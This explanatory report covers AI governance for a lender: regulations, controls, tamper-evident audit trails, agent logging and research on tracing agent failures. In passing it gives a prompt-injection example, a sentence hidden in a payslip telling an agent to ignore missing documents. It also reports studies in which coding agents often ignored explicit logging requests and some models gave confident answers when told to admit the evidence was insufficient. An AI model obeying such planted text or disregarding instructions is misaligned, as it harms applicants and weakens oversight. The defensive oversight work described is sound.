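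Consumer credit law adds a right that does not depend on this boundary. Under a 2023 EU directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

These rights give the lender a second route to review, which starts with the applicant instead of a random sample. They could have helped the carpenter, who knew her own income. But the same staff would handle these requests, so if 15 applicants a day asked for a ten-minute review, they would use 15 of the 144 places. The requests would also rarely catch loans that the lender should not have made, because hardly anyone contests an approval.

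### Banking rules in the United States and Singapore

The three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the agencies, describes the approach as risk-based in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and adds that smaller banks may also need the guidance if they rely heavily on models. The OCC has also withdrawn its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

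The new guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots built on language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance still covers other AI models, so a large US bank would have to consider it for a model like the lender's.

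This boundary depends on the type of technology, whereas the EU classifies systems by their use. If the lender replaced its model with a language-model agent that assessed loans, the EU would still treat it as credit scoring. In the United States, the guidance would no longer cover the system, even though its behaviour would be harder to predict. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still entitle declined applicants to specific reasons, but an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the controls for agents themselves. The agencies plan to request information on AI models, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

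SR 26-2 also has limited force. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but will act when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Banks can therefore avoid pointless paperwork, but a weak control may draw no criticism until it has contributed to such practices or a breach.

Singapore has started with the agents that the US guidance leaves out. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), working with financial and technology companies, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann, explains that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. SAFR therefore calls for limits on what an agent may do, a check on each action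 before the agent takes it, and records that let people review and remedy bad outcomes.

At the lender, such a check might let an agent request a missing payslip but block it from altering an applicant's recorded income. People would set the limits in advance instead of reviewing each action, which saves them time but prevents only the mistakes they have foreseen. An agent that read the carpenter's latest month of income, as the new rule instructed, would have stayed within its limits. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) also stresses that SAFR is a proposal and creates no supervisory expectations.

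### What frameworks and certificates leave unmeasured

Two voluntary documents help organisations set up the whole process. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, divides the work into four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibilities, "map" covers the purpose of a system and the people it affects, "measure" covers tests and monitoring, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks. NIST does not certify that organisations follow the framework, so a company's claim to follow it is the company's own assessment. Two companies can both follow it and still have very different error rates.

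ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation decides which activities the management system covers, selects controls and justifies those it leaves out. An outside certification body then audits the arrangements before issuing a certificate. Because the organisation chooses what is covered, customers should check whether the certificate applies to the product in question.

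The certificate does not measure how often a model is wrong or how many errors reviewers catch, so the lender could have held one on the day it wrongly declined the carpenter. Certification would still have been useful, because an organisation without assigned roles or regular reviews is less likely to find such a fault. But the lender would also need its own measures of results.

### The lender's controls

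The controls below assume that the lender operates in the EU, built its model itself and has decided to meet the high-risk duties without relying on the exemption for older systems. The evidence includes results wherever possible, because a signed policy doesn't show that anyone follows it. For the daily reviews, one result is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. Seeded errors are recommendations that the lender knows are wrong and places among the reviewers' real cases. The owners are also assumed, and a smaller lender might combine some of the roles, but the head of internal audit should not own any control that the audit examines.

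| Control | Owner | Evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every AI use and rank its risk | Chief risk officer | Dated list, with reasons for each ranking and a record of uses added or stopped | Lender's own rule |
| Assess risks, including foreseeable misuse | Head of credit risk | Assessment, with revisions after changes and incidents | AI Act, Article 9 |
| Assess the impact on applicants' rights before first use | Compliance manager | Completed assessment and notice to the authority | AI Act, Article 27 |
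| Compare recorded income with the latest tax return | Head of data | Number of mismatches held for review, and how many were real errors | Lender's own rule |
| Approve changes to the model, its data or the cut-off | Head of credit risk | Test results overall and by group, with the reasons for approval | AI Act, Article 17 |
| Record events and keep the logs | Head of engineering | A sample of old decisions that staff can reconstruct from the logs | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 |
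| Review 144 recommendations a day | Head of lending | Time per file, corrections and share of seeded errors caught | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Review decisions when applicants ask | Complaints manager | Requests, waiting times and decisions reversed | Data protection and consumer credit law |
| Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Model monitoring manager | Error and repayment figures by group, alerts and action taken | AI Act, Articles 26, 72 and 73 |
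| Audit the controls and the rules behind them | Head of internal audit | Findings, and proof that the repairs worked | Lender's own rule |

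## Deciding what the audit trail records

The EU AI Act will require the lender's system to record events, but mostly leaves the lender to decide which ones. It is better to start from the questions an investigator will ask about a disputed decision than from a list of everything the software could log, because that list has no natural end. The investigator will ask what was running at the time, what had changed, and who authorised the change, on what evidence and within what limits.

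In the carpenter's case, the audit trail recorded the answers to all of these questions except the one about limits, because the head of credit risk had not set any. She could, for example, have limited the new income rule to employees until someone had tested it separately on self-employed applicants.

### What existing records leave out

Most organisations that build AI systems already keep records that answer some of these questions. Developers use a model card to describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail, which covers the evidence and some of the limits. But the lender's card would not have included the new income rule, because the model itself had not changed.

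Developers usually compile such documents by hand, and Nirujan and colleagues found that those written after development can quickly stop matching the data, code and settings. One tool in their review, DocML, prompts developers to update the documentation in the program where they write their code. This keeps the description current, but it doesn't show what the system was like six weeks ago or who agreed to change it.

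Experiment trackers keep more history. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLflow, a widely used tracker, stores the settings, results and files of each training run. MLflow also has a registry where a team can number its models and mark one as in production. A tracker can therefore show which model a team promoted and how it scored, but it may not show that anyone decided to promote it. In one project the paper describes, a release script moves a model to the "Production" stage automatically.

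Ordinary server logs record requests, errors and response times. They might show that the carpenter's application arrived at 10:42 and that the system answered in a fifth of a second, but the entry would look the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Nirujan and colleagues also note that data platforms, model servers and governance tools often monitor separate parts of a system, so staff struggle to tell whether an odd result comes from faulty data, a worse model or a real change among customers.

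A lender could keep all of these records and still have trouble combining them. The same model might be "run 214" in the tracker, "credit service 3.2" on the server, and "the new version" in the email approving it. Someone would have to work out that these names refer to the same model, perhaps long after the people involved had left.

### One format for events and decisions

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail for large language models to solve this problem, though most of it would also work for the lender's model. They treat a model's lifecycle as a series of events and specify what to record about each.

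A company that trains its own base model records where the data came from, what licences apply, how it filtered the data and which tests justified the release. Most companies start their audit trail later, when they choose somebody else's model. They record its exact version, how they obtained it, what its licence forbids, what they intend to use it for and who is responsible for it.

When a team adapts the model, the trail links the new version to a particular dataset and the permission to use it. Some teams adapt a model without retraining it, by changing its instructions, the documents it can search or its safety rules. Ojewale and colleagues want each of these to have a version number too. For evaluations, the trail records what the team tested, the data it used, the results and the known weaknesses.

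The deployment records show which approved version went live, when, where and with what settings. They also show who could change it or restore an earlier version, and whether it was released to all customers or only in a pilot. Once the system is in use, the trail also records routine checks, complaints and incidents, including who dealt with each problem and what they decided. The framework doesn't cover retirement, so a lender would have to add its own events to record, for example, who switched the model off and where its records went.

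All these records share the same core fields, including a unique number, a time, the system and the person or program involved, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A details field holds information specific to the event, and other fields make later alterations detectable. With the identifiers, an investigator can easily look up one deployment and see its training, tests, approvals and settings changes in order, even though different tools wrote the records. An industry can add its own requirements, such as a check for drift at fixed intervals.

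The design is most distinctive in recording three types of human decision as separate events. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a release to more customers. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for example that a licence allows the intended use. Each event includes the person responsible, their reasons or statement, what it applies to, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

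Waivers may be the most useful of these to an auditor. Suppose the head of credit risk lets a model go live before the team has finished testing it on self-employed applicants. A purely technical log would have no entry for the missing test, but a waiver records her name, her reason and the date by which the team must finish. Attestations need more caution, because the trail proves only that someone made them. If the head of data attests that the training data include 5,000 self-employed borrowers, someone still has to count them to check that he is right.

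The system has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of software attached to the training tools, release process and servers record relevant events, and people enter their decisions through a separate tool. The storage layer keeps these records in a single sequence that users can add to but not edit. In the use layer, auditors check that the sequence is intact, reconstruct what happened to a particular model, compare two versions and export relevant records for an investigation or a regulator. The trail can also log these exports to show who has looked at the evidence.

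Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of part of their design in Python as a proof of concept. A developer can attach it to a popular training library with a few lines of code, and a compliance officer can record an approval by answering prompts, without changing the application. They report no field evaluation and leave to future research how developers, auditors and regulators would use such a trail and whether it would change anyone's behaviour. They base their claim that the effort is modest on how little code the tool needs. Getting a busy manager to write down a useful reason may be harder, and their demonstration does not test this.

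### Four linked records at the lender

Suppose the lender switches to the alternative model considered earlier, which is more accurate for the self-employed. The table shows four simplified records from its trail, with assumed details.

| | Dataset approval | Evaluation | Release approval | Cut-off change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 March, 10:14 | 9 March, 16:40 | 11 March, 09:05 | 20 May, 17:52 |
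| Who acted | Head of credit risk | Engineer, using the test software | Head of credit risk | Engineer, at the request of the head of lending |
| Applies to | Dataset 12 | Model 5, trained on dataset 12 | Model 5 in the online loan service | Model 5 in the online loan service |
| Details | Approved for training credit models only | Right for 864 of 900 employees and 86 of 100 self-employed applicants, with a cut-off of 0.80 | Approved because it makes fewer errors among the self-employed. Condition: any new cut-off needs a new test for each group | Cut-off raised from 0.80 to 0.85 because defaults are rising |
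| Linked to | Head of data's report on the dataset | Dataset approval | Evaluation | Release approval |
| Question answered | Who authorised the data, and for what use? | What evidence was there? | Who authorised the model, and within what limits? | What had changed, and what was running afterwards? |

On 1 June the system recommends declining an applicant with a score of 0.83, and she complains. The investigator finds the last change to the cut-off before her application and sees that the old cut-off would have led to the opposite recommendation. The investigator then follows the link to the release approval, which requires a new test for any new cut-off. The trail contains neither that test nor an approval from the head of credit risk, who is responsible for changes to the cut-off. Each record looks normal on its own, and the investigator finds the breach only by following the link between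 them.

A missing record can mean that nobody ran the test, or that somebody ran it on a laptop and the result never reached the trail. The investigator can rule out the second explanation only if the lender's test software always writes a record and staff have no other way to run the test. This is a good reason to capture technical events automatically instead of asking engineers to report them.

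The investigator can also find the other people affected if the trail records each application's score, cut-off and model version. If 30 applicants a day score between 0.80 and 0.85, the new cut-off changed 330 recommendations from approve to decline between 21 and 31 May. The lender can contact those people without waiting for them to complain.

Some systems store these links as a searchable map of datasets, models, activities and people. Nirujan and colleagues describe one for health care, AIPassport, which lets an auditor trace where a dataset came from, how patients' identities were removed and which approvals were recorded.

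### What agents add

The lender's model takes in an application and produces a recommendation, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything. It might read a payslip, request a tax return, ask a second agent to calculate the applicant's average income and enter the result in her file. If the figure is wrong, an investigator needs to know which step caused the error.

The trail therefore needs to record each tool call, including what the agent sent and what came back. It also needs to record the permissions the agent had at that moment, any work it passed to another agent, and the instructions it received. Some of those instructions may come from outside the lender. An applicant could hide a sentence in an uploaded payslip telling the agent to ignore missing documents, so the lender has to keep the payslip as the agent read it, or a reference to a stored copy.

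Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies on how researchers record agents' activity and analyse the results. Existing methods usually capture inputs, outputs and timings well, but are less consistent in recording permissions, the agent's stated reasons and the connections between agents. Wang and colleagues explain that the connections are lost if each agent records only its own work. At the lender, one log might show that the second agent calculated an average, and another that the first agent received a figure. With 1,000 applications a day, nobody could match the two entries unless they shared a request number.

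Developers can record an agent's activity from inside or outside the software that runs it. Recording from inside captures more context, such as the agent's plan, but only what that software exposes. Recording from outside, through a gateway between the agent and its tools, can catch calls that the software fails to report, but is less likely to show which task a call belonged to. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine the two. The lender could reasonably require both for any action that changes a customer's file, and accept the inside record alone when the agent only reads the file.

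Some methods store the plan or explanation that an agent wrote as it worked, while a tool called Watson infers possible reasoning afterwards from the inputs and outputs. The lender should label inferred reasons so that nobody later mistakes them for part of the original record. Even an explanation that the agent wrote at the time shows only what it wrote, and something else may have determined what it did.

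Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, propose a fixed set of fields for each action an agent requests: the agent's identity, the operation, what it would affect, the purpose, the context, the supporting evidence and the time. Software outside the agent then allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person, and records the result with its reasons and the version of the rules it applied. If the lender's agent asked to correct an income figure, the record would show whether the supporting tax return was missing, out of date or contradicted by another document.

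Because the rules are fixed, an investigator can resubmit a request under the rules in force that day and get the same answer. The agent may behave differently the second time, so she cannot rely on rerunning it the way she reran the carpenter's application. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their system mainly on 60,000 synthetic cases, where its decision matched the predetermined answer 98.9 per cent of the time and it never allowed an action it should have stopped. The tests did not cover whether the records would help somebody investigate a real failure.

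### Records held by different firms

The lender bought its tool for sorting job applications, so the supplier knows how the tool was trained and tested, while the lender knows how its recruiters use it. Neither can reconstruct a disputed decision alone. Ojewale and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant that drafts doctors' notes. A hospital notices that some patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up, often after a doctor had used the assistant. The supplier has the assistant's training and evaluation records. The hospital knows which departments used which version, and could find out how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged. To learn whether the assistant contributed to the delays, investigators would need both sets of records, matched by version and date.

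Suppliers are often unwilling to hand over complete logs, which can contain trade secrets or personal data. The proposed solution is for the supplier to give the customer a signed pointer to a record in the supplier's own log, along with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a digital fingerprint of the file. The customer stores the pointer and these details in its own audit trail. If a dispute arises, an auditor can verify that the supplier's record is the one the pointer refers to.

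A pointer to a record does not include the right to read it, so the lender should negotiate that right before buying the tool. The lender should also require the supplier to give notice of every new version. If the supplier replaces the model without changing the product's name, the lender's trail will show uninterrupted normal operation even though its recruiters are using a different system.

### What projects log in practice

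Developers seldom record the information that these designs call for. The 85 open-source projects mentioned earlier come from a study by Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*. They found 2,937 relevant logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, and classified a sample of 340. Of these, 73.2 per cent recorded only general messages of the kind used for debugging, with no measurements. Another 14.1 per cent recorded training settings, 5.0 per cent model performance and 4.4 per cent the model's weights. The rest were unclear.

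None of the sampled statements recorded a measure of fairness, privacy or explanation, although these projects had installed the tools to calculate them. In one credit-risk project, the developers had calculated fairness measures but saved them in a separate spreadsheet. The log contained no reference to the spreadsheet, so an auditor would have to learn about it some other way.

Foalem and colleagues also surveyed contributors to the projects. Of the 22 who replied, 21 agreed that logging fairness is vital for auditing. Yet while 20 said they considered or recorded ordinary performance measures, none said they did so for measures of whether a model treats similar individuals alike. The survey shows little about developers in general, because the researchers received only 22 replies after collecting 2,735 email addresses, and the questions invited agreement. It does suggest that the obstacle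 is something other than disapproval of the idea, and one respondent blamed a lack of "top-down commitment".

Foalem, Khomh and Li (2023), in *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 110 open-source projects and found about one logging statement for every 290 lines of code. Earlier research on Java programs had found one for every 51. In a sample of about 2,000 statements, 35.8 per cent belonged to model training, 6.2 per cent to evaluation and 3.7 per cent to deployment.

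Specialised tools have done little to change this. Zampetti and colleagues studied 969 projects connected with eight popular tools for managing machine learning. Of the 400 that used MLflow in their code, 189 used it for training and five for deployment. Many projects used the monitoring features of another tracker, Weights & Biases, but mainly to follow experiments. Only 24 projects ran any of the eight tools in their automated build and release process.

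All of these studies count what appears in public code, which may differ from what a bank does in its private systems. Many open-source projects never serve real customers, so they have little deployment to log. A single logging statement can also produce millions of records. The figures are therefore better evidence of developers' habits than of what any company's logs contain. Developers seem to record what helps them get a model working, which is sensible for them but leaves out most of what an investigator would ask about.

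AI coding agents now write much of the code that produces logs, but they do not reliably add the logging that is needed. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 sets of code changes by agents with 3,276 by people. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4 per cent of the projects. When developers explicitly asked for logging, agents did not comply 67 per cent of the time, however specific the request. People made 72.5 per cent of the later repairs to the logging, usually without commenting on the problem. Newer agents may do better, but the paper suggests enforcing logging with automatic checks instead of relying on instructions. At the lender, such a check could change the cut-off in a test system and reject the new code if the change was not recorded.

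### Recording too little or too much

An organisation that records too little discovers the gap when it needs the missing information. Ouatiti and colleagues cite research on large distributed systems in which many failures left no log entry. But recording everything slows systems down and makes the important entries hard to find. Ojewale and colleagues expect a busy AI system to generate millions of records, too many to read without software to summarise and search them.

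One record for each application gives the lender 365,000 records a year, which an ordinary database can handle easily. If an agent took 40 recorded steps on each application, there would be 14.6 million records of those steps. The lender might make only 200 decisions a year about datasets, releases, waivers and settings. The records of these decisions are the most useful for explaining what happened, so they should not be mixed with the agent's file requests. The lender can keep them, along with one short record for each application, in a central trail that links to more detailed logs.

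Wang and colleagues stress that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. If all 40 of the agent's steps were on file but nobody had recorded its permissions, an investigator could not tell whether the agent was allowed to change an income figure.

One way to limit the volume is to require a reason for every field, such as a question it would help answer and a person who would ask it. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude information that nobody yet knows is useful. Before the carpenter complained, few people at the lender would have asked how the system calculated a self-employed applicant's income. The lender can still answer questions that nobody thought of at the time if it keeps what it needs to rerun a decision, which includes the inputs, the settings, and the versions of the model and the code. For an agent that may act differently on each run, the lender also has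 to record the steps the agent took.

Keeping full details for only a random tenth of applications would save space and still let the lender monitor average performance, but the lender would lack those details for nine out of ten people who complained.

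## Protecting the record and checking that it can be used

An investigator can rely on the lender's audit trail only if nobody has altered it. An engineer who raised the cut-off without the required test has a motive to add a false record of one afterwards, and anyone with full access to the database could do so. Cryptography can help an auditor notice such an edit, but it cannot prevent it.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

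A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, but changing one digit produces a completely different one. Constructing another record with the same code is practically impossible. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard function whose codes are 32 bytes long whatever the record's size.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record and the previous hash together:

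h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is the hash function and h_(i-1) is the hash of the previous record. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value instead.

The lender's four records about its new model are the dataset approval, the evaluation, the release approval and the cut-off change. Suppose someone edits the evaluation to show 96 correct recommendations for the self-employed instead of 86. An auditor then recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

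| Record | Stored hash | Recalculated hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dataset approval | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| 2. Evaluation (edited) | b90a | 51f7 | First mismatch |
| 3. Release approval | 24df | 0ad2 | Mismatch |
| 4. Cut-off change | e863 | 9b3c | Mismatch |

The last two records fail, although nobody edited them, because their hashes depend on the evaluation record's hash. If the culprit also replaces the evaluation's stored hash with 51f7, that record passes and the release approval becomes the first to fail. To hide the edit completely, the culprit must also replace every later hash, which a computer can do in seconds.

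### What a chain misses

A chain rebuilt in this way passes every check. So does a chain that has lost its last record, because the first three records still link correctly. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated it, but this works only if the auditor knows the correct last hash from another source.

Digital signatures make a rebuilt chain harder to fake. The head of credit risk signs her approval with a private key that only she holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. She signs the hash of her approval, which depends on every earlier record. If an engineer later edits the evaluation she relied on and rebuilds the chain, her signature no longer matches, and the engineer cannot produce a new one without her key. Signatures are less useful against the lender's own management, which could tell its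 staff to sign a new version.

Records are harder to alter when another team or an outside company administers the store that holds them. Engineers can add records but cannot change existing ones. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a database with write-once settings or, where several companies supply parts of a system, a ledger run by a neutral party.

The lender's software can also send a checkpoint every midnight to an outsider, such as its external auditor or a timestamping service. The checkpoint contains only the number of records and the latest hash, so the recipient learns nothing about any applicant's finances. If the lender later presents a chain with a different hash at that point, or with fewer records, the recipient knows the history has changed. Records added since the last checkpoint are still unprotected, so somebody could rewrite up to a day's worth, or about 1,000 applications.

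| What someone does | Chain alone | Chain with outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or deletes an earlier record and leaves the later hashes alone | Detectable | Detectable |
| Cuts records from the end | Not detectable | Detectable if a checkpoint covered them |
| Rebuilds the chain after an edit | Not detectable | Detectable if a checkpoint covered the edited record |
| Never records an event | Not detectable | Not detectable |
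| Records something false | Not detectable | Not detectable |

For the last two rows, the lender needs evidence from outside the trail. For example, if it sent 1,000 decision letters one day and the trail has only 997 applications for that day, three applications are missing from the trail.

### Proving that one record is genuine

Suppose the carpenter's case goes to court and the lender must prove that it hasn't altered her record. With a chain, it would have to supply every later record up to the next checkpoint, including other people's applications. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. The lender sends this last hash, the root, to the outside party as its checkpoint.

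With four records, an auditor who has the root can check the second record using only the hash of the first and the joint hash of the third and fourth. The auditor hashes the second record, combines the result with the first record's hash, combines that with the joint hash, and compares the outcome with the root.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to this inclusion proof. A million records need 20 levels of pairing, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The lender's 365,000 applications a year would need 19 hashes. A similar short proof can show that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's records unchanged.

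### Signed models and provenance records

Hashes and signatures can also protect the model. A supplier hashes the model's files and signs the list of hashes, and the lender's server recalculates the hashes before loading the model. If a file has changed since the supplier signed the list, the server does not run the model. The developer also states in a signed provenance record which data, code and settings produced the model.

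These methods include release pipelines that block an update unless software can verify its provenance, and machine-readable lists of a model's software components for auditors. By 2026 the methods were well developed in research but, like the other designs Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, in limited use in real systems.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It is no evidence that the model is accurate or that the developer's statement about the data is true. It covers only the files on the list. The rule that misread the carpenter's income was in separate code, so a signed model would have passed the check on the day the lender declined her. The lender would also have to sign that code and the cut-off.

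### Access, privacy and retention

The most useful records for an investigator are often the most private. The lender needs the carpenter's income, and perhaps her tax return, to rerun her application, but most people who use the trail don't need to see them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend favoring metadata over raw text and keeping fuller content in separate logs with stricter access. They also warn against using an audit trail as an excuse to watch workers or users.

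Removing a record from an append-only trail breaks the chain, which makes it hard to delete personal data stored there. The lender can instead put only a hash of the application in the trail and store the application elsewhere. The chain then still verifies after the lender deletes the application. However, simple data can be guessed from its hash. If the lender hashed only an annual income in whole euros, someone could try every figure up to 200,000 in less than a second. The lender should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing, store that number with the application, and delete both together.

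Once the lender deletes a record, it can still show that the record existed but can no longer rerun the decision. Beyond any legal minimum, how long to keep records depends on when people are likely to complain and what the records contain. The lender might keep approvals and settings for ten years, since they contain little about customers, and an agent's detailed logs for one year.

Strict access limits also have a drawback. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's language model, Claude, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, attributes the problem to three overlapping faults. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model until 29 August, when a routine change to the distribution of traffic increased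 the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software overlook the most probable next word.

Anthropic's privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported, so engineers could not examine many of the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults. The company does not estimate how much time this added to the investigation. Its evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change. They could have investigated that connection using a chronological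 list of changes, without reading anyone's conversation.

Anthropic responded by promising continuous quality tests on the live system and better tools for investigating the feedback that users choose to send. It did not respond by opening all conversations to its engineers. The lender could make a similar compromise. An investigator could open the file of anyone who complains, but would need the compliance manager's approval to look for a pattern in other people's files. The approval might cover 50 files for five days, and the trail would record each file the investigator opened.

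### Testing the trail before it is needed

The lender can test its audit trail with a reconstruction drill. An auditor picks old decisions and gives staff only the applicant's name and the date of each. Within an hour, the staff must identify the model version, the cut-off and the income rule used, find out who approved each of them, and rerun the application to get the same score.

Suppose the auditor draws 20 applications at random from the past year. A version that was live for only nine days handled 9,000 of the year's 365,000 applications, so the sample will probably include none of them. The auditor therefore adds five applications from short-lived versions.

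In this drill, with assumed results, staff reconstruct 17 of the 20 random cases in time, typically in 25 minutes. Another takes three hours because the approval is in somebody's email. For the other two, the rerun gives a different score because nobody kept the old income code. Staff reconstruct only two of the five cases from short-lived versions because the old code is missing there too.

The success rate on the random cases is 85 per cent, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent. The drill is more useful for exposing faults than for estimating the success rate. The lender can start keeping every version of the income code, move approvals out of email, and repeat the drill with new cases three months later.

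A second measure is the share of releases with a matching approval. The auditor should count the releases from the servers, because a count from the trail would leave out any release that bypassed it. If the servers show 52 releases in a year and 47 have an earlier approval in the trail, the share is about 90 per cent. The auditor should examine the other five individually. An approval dated the day after a release may be late paperwork for an emergency repair, or an attempt to cover up a missing decision.

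The lender should also check that the configuration in the trail matches what is running on every server. Suppose it has six servers that share applications equally, and one still uses the old cut-off of 0.80 although the trail shows 0.85. Of the 30 applicants a day who score between the two cut-offs, about five will get a different recommendation than the other servers would have given, and the trail will show the wrong cut-off for all five.

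Finally, the lender can test its protection by tampering with a copy of the trail. Someone outside the engineering team edits one record, deletes another, removes the last ten records and rebuilds part of the chain. The lender should record whether the checks catch each change and how long a person takes to respond. The tester should also hold back a checkpoint to see whether anyone notices.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

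Staff who pass such drills can say what happened, but they may not be able to say which of an agent's steps led to a failure. Researchers have tested whether language models can identify those steps from the logs.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. The highest accuracy any automated method reached was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

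Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps how each step uses information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With the best of three language models, it identified the agent in 72.3 per cent of the same 184 cases and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. Stronger models probably explain part of the progress, since one of the simple methods from 2025 now finds the step in up to 37.5 per cent of cases.

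In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from a user's complaint and work backwards, much as the lender's investigator does. When no user has complained, as in Who&When, their method writes a substitute complaint from the information about the failure. They report that it found the step more often than the best earlier method they tested, by 37 per cent on one part of Who&When and 14 per cent on the other. These are relative gains, so they can't be compared directly with DeFA's percentages.

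DeFA scored even higher, at 80.3 per cent for identifying the step, on 300 cases from a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), each case in that benchmark began as a successful run and was kept only if inserting one error made it fail. This makes the labels more reliable, but an artificial error may be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that predictors that never compare one step with another could use cues in Who&When Pro to match or beat the language model GPT-4.1.

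A method can also score well because of where the failure label falls in the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always blames the last step and never reads the log. It was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data, mainly because most of the agents had given up and the label was placed where they stopped. Several published methods beat such rules on other data. A lender buying a diagnostic tool should ask how much better the tool is than this rule on failures like the lender's own.

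The results also depend on what the log contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, studied 220 failures. They identified the step at fault 17 per cent of the time from the agents' outputs alone, and 30 per cent of the time when they also had the inputs and the system's configuration. They judged that developers could not reliably determine what caused the failure in at least 21 per cent of the original Who&When cases, because those logs contain only outputs.

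An organisation's logs may be enough to detect a failure but not to find its origin. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, removed information from artificial logs to test what a diagnosis needs. When the logs kept only the general fields that common logging standards cover, five language models still detected nearly every failure but located its origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time. With full logs, they located it in 34 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For real agents' failures, they located it in only 10 to 24 per cent of cases, even with full logs.

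Zhu and Pu also created pairs of failures with different origins but identical visible logs, and told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, two of the five models still named a single origin every time. An investigator who uses a language model should therefore ask it for the log entries that rule out other explanations, and treat a confident answer without them as a guess.

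### Why a sound record does not establish cause

A log records what happened, but a claim about what caused it also depends on what would have happened without the supposed cause. A single rerun was enough to test the income rule, but an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a control to test whether changing one action in a failed run makes the agent more likely to succeed. A language model reads the run and proposes a replacement action. The software restores the situation just before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the first. The control is needed because agents succeeded in 27.7 per cent of reruns from a random step without any correction.

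Canale and Soulis tested how well 13 models could repair 62 failures in a simulated back office. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the control, and there were five failures that no model could repair. GPT-6 Astra ranked first at picking the step that most other models blamed, but eighth at repairing the failures. Agreement among readers of a log is therefore weak evidence that they have found the cause.

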